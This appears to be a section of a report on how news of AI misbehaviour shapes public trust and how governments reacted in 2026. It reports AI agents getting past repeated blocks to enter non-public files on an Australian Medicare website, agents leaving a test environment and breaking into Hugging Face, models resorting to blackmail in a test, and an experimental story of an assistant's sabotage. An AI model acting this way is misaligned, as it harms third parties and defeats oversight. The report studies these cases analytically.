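Earlier poll questions are harder to interpret. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 59.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". Respondents may have been thinking of moral boundaries for scientists, such as limits on genetic research, which a scientist could cross using an AI system that did exactly as instructed.

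A poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), asked 2,000 adults in September 2025 whether people could use AI in dangerous ways, "for instance" to develop weapons or to blackmail users. 63% said yes. Someone who feared only biological weapons and someone who feared only blackmail would both have said yes, and suggesting examples makes agreement more likely. The wording also differs from Anthropic's test, in which the model did not blackmail a user.

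In November, after the incidents and the elections, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked directly about trust in the leaders of major AI companies, not in AI systems. A respondent could give the leaders a low rating and still expect an AI assistant to follow instructions.

A more useful question would describe a specific limit. For example, pollsters could ask people how often in 10,000 sessions they would expect an AI assistant told never to send an email without approval to send one without approval anyway. They could ask separately whether people would let such an assistant into their own mailbox. Repeating both questions every few months would show how far a new report changed people's expectations and their willingness to rely on an assistant. Comparing the first answer with a measured failure rate would show whether people trusted the assistant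 too much or too little, but companies would have to publish that rate.

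## Experiments on how a report changes a reader's trust

Experiments can isolate the effect of one report, which polls can't separate from the effect of everything else people heard in the same month. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, so the groups differ, on average, only in what they read. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the text is the likely cause.

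The artificial setting is a drawback of these experiments. Participants read a short text for pay and usually answer questions straight afterwards. Most experiments also measure something close to trust, such as a moral judgement or an opinion about AI's effect on society. Few measure whether people would rely on a system without checking it.

### From one AI system to all of them

An incident could reduce trust in the system involved, or in AI systems generally. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two experiments on spillover from one AI system to others.

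In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an assistant whose department had an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment so that it could blame the damage for falling behind, which disrupted its coworkers' work. In the other, it installed ordinary software. The experiment also randomly varied whether the assistant was described as a chatbot or a person. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do various wrong things.

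People who read about a chatbot's sabotage gave chatbot assistants in general an average rating of 3.93, compared with 2.74 among those who read about a harmless chatbot. For human assistants, the averages were 3.49 and 2.67. The increase was larger for chatbots, but the difference between the two increases may have been due to chance.

In their second experiment, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked 684 people to rate AIs in general and humans in general. People who had read about an AI's sabotage rated AIs in general worse than those who had read about a harmless AI, with averages of 3.61 and 2.51 (higher scores are worse). Reading about sabotage by a named person hardly changed the rating of humans in general, which averaged 4.15 with the sabotage and 4.05 without it.

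Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. The term describes the changes in the ratings better than their level, because even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to do wrong than humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people know humanity is varied and have stable expectations of it, but have too little experience of AI to have formed a settled view.

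The second experiment made three changes at once, so it can't show which one removed the spillover between humans. It named the assistant, widened the group from assistants to all humans or all AIs, and asked every participant about both groups. Across the two experiments, the researchers excluded about 18% of the people they recruited, many of whom had failed to identify whether the assistant was an AI or a person, so the remaining participants may have been unusually attentive readers. The story also stated that the assistant meant to do harm, which real reports can seldom establish. The ratings are closest to what Mayer and colleagues call integrity, so they don't show whether anyone would have stopped using an assistant.

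In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) examined errors instead of sabotage. Across 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total, on subjects such as government benefits and law enforcement, people generalised an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more broadly than a person's failure to other people. The researchers attribute this to a belief that algorithms are more alike than people are, not to a general dislike of algorithms.

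These studies also used short hypothetical stories and recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Their result conflicts with Manoli and colleagues' first experiment, where the spillover was about as large for human assistants as for chatbots. Manoli and colleagues suggest that personal assistants may also seem much alike because they share an occupation. If that is right, spillover depends on how similar the members of a group appear, and it affects AI systems more because many people can't tell them apart.

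*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which participants worked with several algorithms on prediction tasks. When one performed badly, participants became less willing to use unrelated ones. Because the experiment observed what people did, it is stronger evidence about reliance than a questionnaire rating, but participants were reacting to their own experience rather than to something they had read.

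Spillover is sometimes reasonable. Models from several companies resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's test, so a reader who learned of one had some reason to suspect the others. Uber's fatal crash gave much less reason to suspect other companies' cars. Manoli and colleagues did not tell participants whether other assistants shared Ezal's software, and someone who knows little about AI should draw some conclusion about the whole group from one member. Participants did distinguish the assistant from AIs in general, as the sabotage raised the assistant's rating by 2.79 points and the rating of all AIs by 1.10, about 39% as much. Judging whether that is too much would require knowing how strongly failures in different systems are correlated.

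Laboratory experiments described in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people judge AI by what humans find difficult. They read too much into an AI's failures at tasks that are easy for humans and its successes at tasks that are hard for them. Waiting for permission before sending a letter is easy for a person, so a report that an assistant failed to wait might lead readers to think it incompetent at everything, even if it writes excellent letters. Conversely, they might wrongly assume that a system able to solve hard mathematical problems must be able to follow a simple instruction.

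### Texts that warn of danger

Many people hear about AI risk through general warnings from experts or campaigners that don't describe a particular incident. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, included such a warning in an experiment mainly about wording. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading excerpts from three articles.

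For 97 of them, the articles described severe dangers, and one compared the power that AI may soon have with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing can make AI systems safe. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for the change in views on AI's effect on society and about 37 for the change on safety testing. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the answers are if people's views changed than if they did not, so a very large one is strong evidence of a change but doesn't mean that the change was large.

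The data did not clearly show whether readers changed their minds about the possibility of humans losing control of AI, the question closest to whether AI stays within intended limits. There was moderate evidence that readers did not change their minds about how much responsibility users and developers bear for harm.

Hou and colleagues compared the 97 readers only with their own earlier answers, which weakens this part of the study. People who answer a question, read several pages of warnings and then answer again can guess what the researchers expect, and they may also answer differently just because it is the second time. The other 718 participants read neutral texts between their two surveys, so comparing the changes in the two groups would have dealt with much of this problem.

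The result on safety testing has a further weakness, because people answered different questions before and after reading. If the later questions described harder problems, confidence would have fallen whatever people had read. The result on losing control is also harder to interpret because its questions differed too. The finding that readers became less positive about AI is the most secure of the three, because it came from a single general question about society.

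Studies that compare separate groups avoid some of these difficulties. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested one-sentence framings of AI, some with pictures. The differences in support for developing AI were small: 58% among people who read no such sentence, 59% among those who read that AI could make people safer and improve their lives, and 55% among those who read that it could disrupt lives and end humanity.

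A later experiment, published in the same journal, *Science Communication*, in 2025, used longer texts. Its 3,165 American respondents, surveyed in May 2024, read either a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, a matching article on its risks, or only a short definition of AI. The two articles covered the same subjects. On education, for example, the first described the prospect of personalised teaching and the second the risk that pupils might no longer learn to write. The articles markedly affected respondents' beliefs about AI and their support for developing it. Because respondents were randomly assigned what to read, this is better evidence than Hou and colleagues' that a single article can change opinion. But the article on risks predicted general harms rather than reporting an incident, and the questions were about jobs, health care and similar matters, so the experiment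 can't show how much a report of disobedience would change trust.

In a 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, people who read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence remained just as concerned about the harm AI does now, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. This is evidence against press critics' fear that stories about extinction distract people from present harm. It doesn't address the complaint that editors run frightening stories in place of more useful ones.

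### News of progress

Reports can affect trust even when nothing has gone wrong. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) gave 1,491 members of a nationally representative American panel three paragraphs of science news, on language, medicine and dating. They randomly assigned participants to read either three paragraphs about advances in AI or three about advances that didn't involve AI. After each paragraph, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted the advance, based on what they had read.

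They trusted the AI advances less in every field. The gap was small for medicine (0.23 standard deviations), larger for language (0.75) and very large for dating (1.22). A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.

However, the advances in each pair were quite different. For dating, one group read about chatbots that act as romantic partners and the other about the brain chemistry of love. Somebody may distrust the first and accept the second without having any view of AI, since one is a product and the other a scientific finding. For language, participants read about either OpenAI's GPT models or how babies learn from rhythm. The medical pair, an AI program that detects cervical cancer and an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, was the best matched and had the smallest gap. A fairer test would describe the same advance twice and mention AI in only one version.

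Nikolova and Angrisani also asked how afraid or excited each paragraph made people, how well they understood it and whether what it described could benefit humanity. The answers accounted for about 90% of the small trust gap in medicine and 46% of the gap in language, where fear mattered most. But participants rated their feelings and their trust together, so distrust may have caused some of the fear. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it can't show that good news about AI lowered anyone's trust. It does suggest that people may trust an AI product less than other new things even before any report of misbehaviour.

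### Human-like wording

Writers often describe AI systems as if they were people who think, want and decide. Critics argue that this misleads readers about what the systems can do. The main part of Hou and colleagues' experiment tested the critics' assumption that such wording changes what readers believe.

The researchers took explanatory articles about two kinds of AI, the language models behind chatbots and the systems that recommend products and films, and edited each article into two versions without changing the facts. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Between 162 and 191 people read each of the four resulting packets.

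When results for both kinds of AI were combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence favoured little or no effect on seven outcomes, weakly favoured an effect on one (whether AI would match human teachers), and was inconclusive on the rest, including loss of control. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that human-like wording doesn't change people's general opinions of AI in a single sitting, but weaker evidence about whether it makes them expect chatbots to escape control.

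*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), a German study, came to a different conclusion about trust itself. In one of its two experiments, 862 people read a news-style article about AI as a source of scientific information. They trusted AI more if the article stressed progress instead of risk, and more still if it used machine-like wording. In the other experiment, 868 people talked to a chatbot, and human-like cues improved evaluations by making people feel that somebody was present. Silva Luna and colleagues describe the effects as modest.

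The two studies may both be right, because they asked about different things. Wording may affect trust in AI as a source of information even if it does not affect opinions about jobs and safety testing. But the evidence on trust is mixed. Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Inie and colleagues in which human-like descriptions made no difference to participants' trust in AI products overall.

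Neither study tested words such as "rogue" and "escaped", which reporters used in 2026 and which go well beyond describing a program as thinking. An experiment on those words would need to give two groups the same facts about the Hugging Face break-in, with "went rogue" in one version and a plain account of what the agents did in the other. Until someone runs it, the idea that such words damage trust more than the facts alone would is a guess.

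### The break-in as a campaign message

Campaigners for AI regulation test which arguments persuade people, much as advertisers do. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). On each of 15 screens, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst.

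This method ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them changed a reader's mind, so even the message that comes last could be persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues work for groups that campaign on AI or advise on policy. They also wrote the messages themselves, so the theme that lost may have done so because of less persuasive wording. One message about mental health did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme.

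They argue that extinction is too remote from people's lives to move them. Nine months later, the break-in at Hugging Face gave campaigners a real event to point to. Engagious, an American research company, used it in focus groups where participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

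The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the break-in, which it reports had "a sizable persuasive effect". Risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to participants. Most had not heard of the break-in before, and many were horrified.

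Engagious did not name a client in this summary or give the number of participants or their scores, so readers can't tell who paid for the tests, how large the "sizable" effect was, or whether it came from only a handful of people. Someone evidently wanted a message in favour of regulation, because the company tested that script against an opposing one and found the opposing one full of weak arguments.

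Even with full figures, the two rounds would not be a randomised comparison, because everyone in July heard one script and everyone in August heard the other. The August participants may have been easier to persuade to begin with. They had also lived through two or three more weeks of news, in which Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins of their own. Engagious also made other changes to the script, dropping an argument that AI makes people dumber, adding one that it is dehumanising, and openly acknowledging that the dangers sound like science fiction. Any of these could have contributed to the better reception. In a focus group, people also hear each other's reactions, so one horrified participant can influence the rest.

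A proper test would randomly assign people to hear one of two scripts that differ only in that passage. If 50% of one group found catastrophe plausible and 60% of the other did, researchers would need about 390 people per script to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Some of the effect may have come from the claim of deception, which later evidence hardly supports. Engagious summarises its example as a model that left its isolated environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Both rounds took place before 26 August, when outside investigators reported only rare and weak signs that the agents meant to deceive humans.

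The focus groups may still help to explain why polls moved so little that summer. A report can't affect people who never hear it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hearing about the break-in lowers a person's confidence in AI by ten points and that one adult in five hears about it. The national average then falls by two points, which is usually too small a change to detect by comparing two polls of a thousand people each. A report can therefore have a strong effect on people who are made to listen to it and barely change the national average.

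### How long the effects last

Nobody knows how long a report of AI misbehaviour affects its readers. Hou and colleagues measured only immediate effects, and Nikolova and Angrisani surveyed their participants only once. Manoli and colleagues did not test whether spillover persists. They suggest asking people again weeks or months later.

The immediate effect may fade as people forget the text or read other things, in which case these experiments overstate what a single report does. But Hou and colleagues point out that small effects may build up over many articles, so a phrase that does nothing in one sitting could matter after years of repetition. A follow-up survey would show whether the effect fades. Testing whether effects build up would need an experiment in which people read different news for months.

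Some indirect evidence suggests that a report's effects on trust can last. Americans' fear of self-driving cars was still almost as high a year after the crashes of 2018, and a false claim can continue to influence people after it has been corrected. But drivers kept hearing about self-driving cars throughout that year, so the original reports may not be the reason their fear lasted.

### Winning trust back

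Trust after a failure depends partly on how people learn from what the system does next. Biswas and colleagues studied this learning in 240 participants, who each made 30 decisions with help from a simulated AI system. The system checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about pictures, with a fixed accuracy in each task. Participants chose each time whether to accept its answer, and regularly estimated its accuracy. Because the researchers had set the accuracy, they could calculate how much each result should have changed a participant's estimate.

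Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. At that rate, trust would recover slowly after a failure. Suppose a failure leaves a user far too pessimistic about a reliable system, and each week of good performance should close a fifth of the remaining gap between the user's estimate and the system's actual reliability. After five weeks, a user who learned correctly would have closed about two-thirds of the original gap, while one who learned at half that rate would have closed about two-fifths.

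Slow learning also protects trust when a system starts to fail. Explaining why trust might be easier to lose than to regain requires evidence that people react more strongly to failures than to successes. Biswas and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which a few visible errors sharply reduced people's trust and led them to abandon algorithms that were better than the alternative. Their own participants, however, under-reacted overall. The findings may differ because their participants saw many results in a row, whereas a single conspicuous error could affect someone more if they have seen little else.

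Participants also carried beliefs over from one task to the next. If a participant's estimate at the end of one task was ten points higher, their first estimate in the next was three to four points higher, although the system's accuracy at the two tasks was unrelated. A company can therefore repair trust easily, because a good record at checking grammar will make users more confident about something else. That confidence is a poor guide for users, since checking grammar flawlessly is no evidence that an assistant will wait for permission before it sends a letter.

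The experiment covered ordinary mistakes, which are failures of ability, and did not include a system that did something its user had forbidden. Trust in integrity may not recover in the same way, because good behaviour is harder to interpret. Every correct answer shows some ability, but an assistant that asks before sending a letter may just not have met the situation in which it would ignore its instruction to ask. These experiments also did not test what a company can do to restore trust, such as apologising, explaining the cause or letting outsiders check the repair.

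People who only read about AI have even less to learn from. The owner of an assistant can check her sent folder every evening, and as she sees that nothing has gone wrong, her trust can recover at whatever rate she learns. A newspaper reader sees a report of the failure but no reports of the days without failures that follow.

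## What governments did after the reports

Governments can order companies to hand over records, but first they have to learn that something has happened. Australia found out that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites because OpenAI told it by email. The government has since promised a regulator that can penalise AI companies. In the United States, President Trump responded to the year's break-ins with a voluntary agreement, and Congress had passed no law in response by early December.

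### An email to a public inbox

Services Australia, a government agency, runs a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's researchers had an internal model look up public spending on medicine. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model ran into repeated blocks, found a way around them, opened non-public files on the Medicare site and wrote files to its server (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, transcript, 24 September 2026). He said there was no evidence that it had reached anyone's personal details.

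The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to search its old test records, and it had recorded the incident by 12 August, but it did not tell the government until 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the government's response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November. OpenAI had emailed an address where the public can report security flaws, and nobody at Services Australia noticed for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, set up earlier that year, heard about it only on 19 September.

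These messages also show that, before the public knew of the incident, Services Australia marked its impact as "low" and a briefing for the minister on 18 September stated that it had no regulatory implications. The briefing also warned of media interest, because AI security was already getting extensive coverage. Staff worried that OpenAI, which had just disclosed six other incidents, might announce this one before the government did. Six days later Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable", ordered an urgent review and said the incident would inform the government's AI legislation.

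The low rating and the strong reaction are consistent because the staff were rating the damage to one website that held no sensitive data. By that measure the incident was minor. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian data breaches, including two in 2022, at the phone company Optus and the insurer Medibank, that each affected more than nine million people. Albanese was reacting to what the incident implied about AI agents and the companies that run them, because an agent had persisted after being refused and its maker had waited a month to tell the victim. Kasperson and colleagues call what an event implies in this way its signal value.

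### What the committee asked OpenAI

On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Press accounts of the hearing focus much more on the delay and the company's conduct than on why the model behaved as it did.

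Kwon began with an apology and conceded most of the points members raised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the company's response "not good enough" and said it should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. When members asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen a technical problem and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

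Kwon said that the break-in was "not super-sophisticated" and that OpenAI now monitored models in training as they worked, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. As evidence that this helped, he said that a week before the hearing OpenAI had warned New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, much faster than the earlier 29 days. This suggests that the company was getting better at reporting break-ins but had not yet managed to prevent them.

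In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the committee was mainly testing OpenAI's integrity. This was a sensible use of one hearing, since members could check dates and emails but not an unreleased model. But apologising for a delay and promising to be quicker do not by themselves make a company's agents less likely to break in.

Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases, but the committee could not test whether Anthropic's review would have caught one.

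### What Australia decided

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching security rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. OpenAI does not face prosecution. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

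Ministers described mandatory incident reporting more firmly than the review did. Albanese listed it among the recommendations, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an article on a site that tracks such cases, quotes the review as asking the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. Another recommendation suggests legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, which might make them more willing to report them.

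Under the review, officials are also to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply if a company's AI model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. OpenAI has said it never intended the Medicare break-in, but lack of intent might not be a sufficient defence against such a charge. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

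Australia was already planning an AI law before it knew about the breach. In July, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced national AI standards in a media release, *AI in Australia's interests*, and said they expected parliament to legislate early in 2027. Most of the detail in the release concerned the power and water that data centres use and the rights of artists whose work companies want for training, and it mentioned safety only briefly. The regulator, the reporting duty and the possible offence appeared after the breach, so the breach seems to have changed what the law will contain. The government might have added some of this anyway, since the Hugging Face break-in had already made AI agents a public issue.

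### Inquiries and an accord in Washington

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in early September. Axios reported that it was about the Hugging Face break-in, so an incident clearly prompted it. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. That investigation began before Hawley's and, according to Axios, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, although it looked like a response to the summer's break-ins because it was confirmed after them.

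Illinois had also acted before the attack. Its governor signed a law on AI audits on 6 July, five days before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. California and New York's laws requiring developers to report incidents are even older. The idea of audits did not come from the incidents, though they may have made audits more popular with politicians.

President Trump did not accept that warnings about AI called for new rules. In mid-September, Axios reported him saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI and signed a one-page accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order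 and industry accord*).

NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the four measures the companies agreed to. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor assess it, and appoint a board committee to make sure problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that companies should make sure their models do not hack into technical systems or access them in unintended ways, the detail that most clearly shows the influence of the summer's incidents.

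The accord carries no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that companies need not publish the audit results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the president was not serious about the risks.

Trump has since appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The accord's four measures did not include incident reporting, but by mid-October this group had told AI companies to report incidents (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

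In December the companies also agreed to deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to hire their outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Deadlines make a voluntary promise easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But outsiders can't learn what the auditor found unless the company publishes the audit.

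### Bills in Congress

Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would require them to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

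The bill might not have applied to the break-in that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out, and one of the models was available only inside the company. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents attacked a real business, but the drafters did not clearly provide for such a case.

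A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft from June, before the break-in. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the bill's Democratic author was rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand and to require more incident reporting. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

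Congress could pass little AI legislation in the autumn of 2026. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus among lawmakers while Trump remained opposed to regulation. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the November elections was almost gone. The Democrats then won both chambers, which they will control from January.

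Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question did not separate worry about AI agents from anger about data centres. In the same elections, voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres.

Two stronger proposals followed within a month. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would also make developers liable when their models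 take unintended actions against third parties. This liability provision fits what happened to Hugging Face much better than the July bill did.

### The Pentagon and Grok

Widely publicised misbehaviour by an AI system did not stop the US government from buying from its maker in 2025. In July of that year, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI deleted posts, apologised, and blamed a change that had led the chatbot to echo extremist posts by users. On 14 July, six days after the worst posts, the Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

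The department had presumably been preparing the contracts for some time, so the posts came too late to influence its choice of companies, though it could still have delayed the announcement. In its defence, the posts came from a public chatbot whose instructions xAI had just changed, and a version for military offices would have different instructions. But the episode also showed that xAI could release a harmful change to millions of users without catching it first, which should worry a customer buying any version.

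The Australian government reacted strongly to a breach it considered minor, while the Pentagon went ahead with a product after an episode that had caused outrage, so publicity alone does not determine how a government responds. One likely reason for the difference is that Australia was the victim of the breach, whereas the Pentagon was a customer that wanted the product.

### What officials can check for themselves

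Governments have evidence besides news reports and companies' own accounts. In the Medicare case, Services Australia had its own server logs, which staff searched for anything OpenAI's email had left out. It also had specialists who could confirm the flaw by testing the site. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, helped with the forensic investigation. Investigators could establish from this evidence what had happened on the server, but not why the agent had acted as it did or how many other websites it had entered, because OpenAI held those records.

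Outside evaluators can sometimes see such records, as METR and Redwood Research did after the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI set most of the conditions for their work. An auditor with legal powers would not need an invitation, but the accord's auditors will have no such powers. The accord could hardly have been based on their findings either, since the companies were later given until the end of the year to hire them.

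Government testing institutes have an advantage over anyone investigating a single incident because they can give a model the same task many times and count how often it crosses a limit. Australia's institute played little part in the first response to the Medicare breach because nobody told it about the breach for nine days, but it took part in the review. The equivalent body in the United States has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how changes in the center's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

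The bills in Congress differ on who should do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, while the other two would leave the work to independent organisations. Government evaluators would not need to please the company they were testing, but the government would have to compete with that company to hire them. The Australian Computer Society raised the same problem with Australia's plans, asking where the qualified people would come from. Private evaluators may be easier to find, but they have a reason to be lenient if companies choose and pay them. Either kind of evaluator would also need to contain the models better than OpenAI did.

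Some regulators can act before an incident because they already supervise the businesses at risk. PYMNTS reports that bank regulators in several places began addressing the cyber risks of advanced AI months before the White House accord. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend against AI-driven attacks. These regulators could ask banks for evidence directly, and the banks were used to providing it.

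### Better law or hasty law

Some people argue that incidents improve legislation by turning a vague worry into a specific problem with a possible remedy. Hashim and colleagues write that within a few months politicians went from saying that something must be done to producing concrete bills. Albanese called the Medicare breach a clear illustration of why Australia needed standards. The breach showed that companies had no legal duty to report such incidents, a gap few people had reason to notice until a company waited a month to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that disclosure was at their own discretion, and both said they would welcome a duty to report.

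Scholars of risk have long warned against making laws in response to alarming events. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the law scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a vivid event can start a cycle in which media coverage and public alarm reinforce each other until politicians feel they must act, whatever the evidence. One of their examples is Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State. Alarm over the site helped bring about an expensive federal clean-up law, although they considered the evidence of harm to residents weak. On this view, legislators who respond to the latest scare neglect larger dangers that have received no coverage. The Trump administration's objection is broader, because it opposes binding rules for AI in general, not only those that legislators write in a hurry.

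The American bills give each side some support. Lieu and Moran introduced theirs two days after OpenAI's announcement, and it might not have covered the break-in. The SAFE draft came more than four months later and dealt directly with harm to third parties. This fits the idea that incidents help legislators who take time to study them. But different people wrote the two bills, and Lieu and Moran may simply have wanted a power to shut systems down, regardless of what had happened at Hugging Face.

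Hashim and colleagues see delay as the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, since most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Australia's review took less than seven weeks, but the law will not reach parliament until 2027, which leaves time to correct mistakes. Members of parliament will find mistakes harder to correct if the government keeps the review itself secret, as it has so far, apparently for reasons of national security. They can read the 18 recommendations but not the findings behind them, so they can't judge whether the evidence supports a new criminal offence or only a duty to report.
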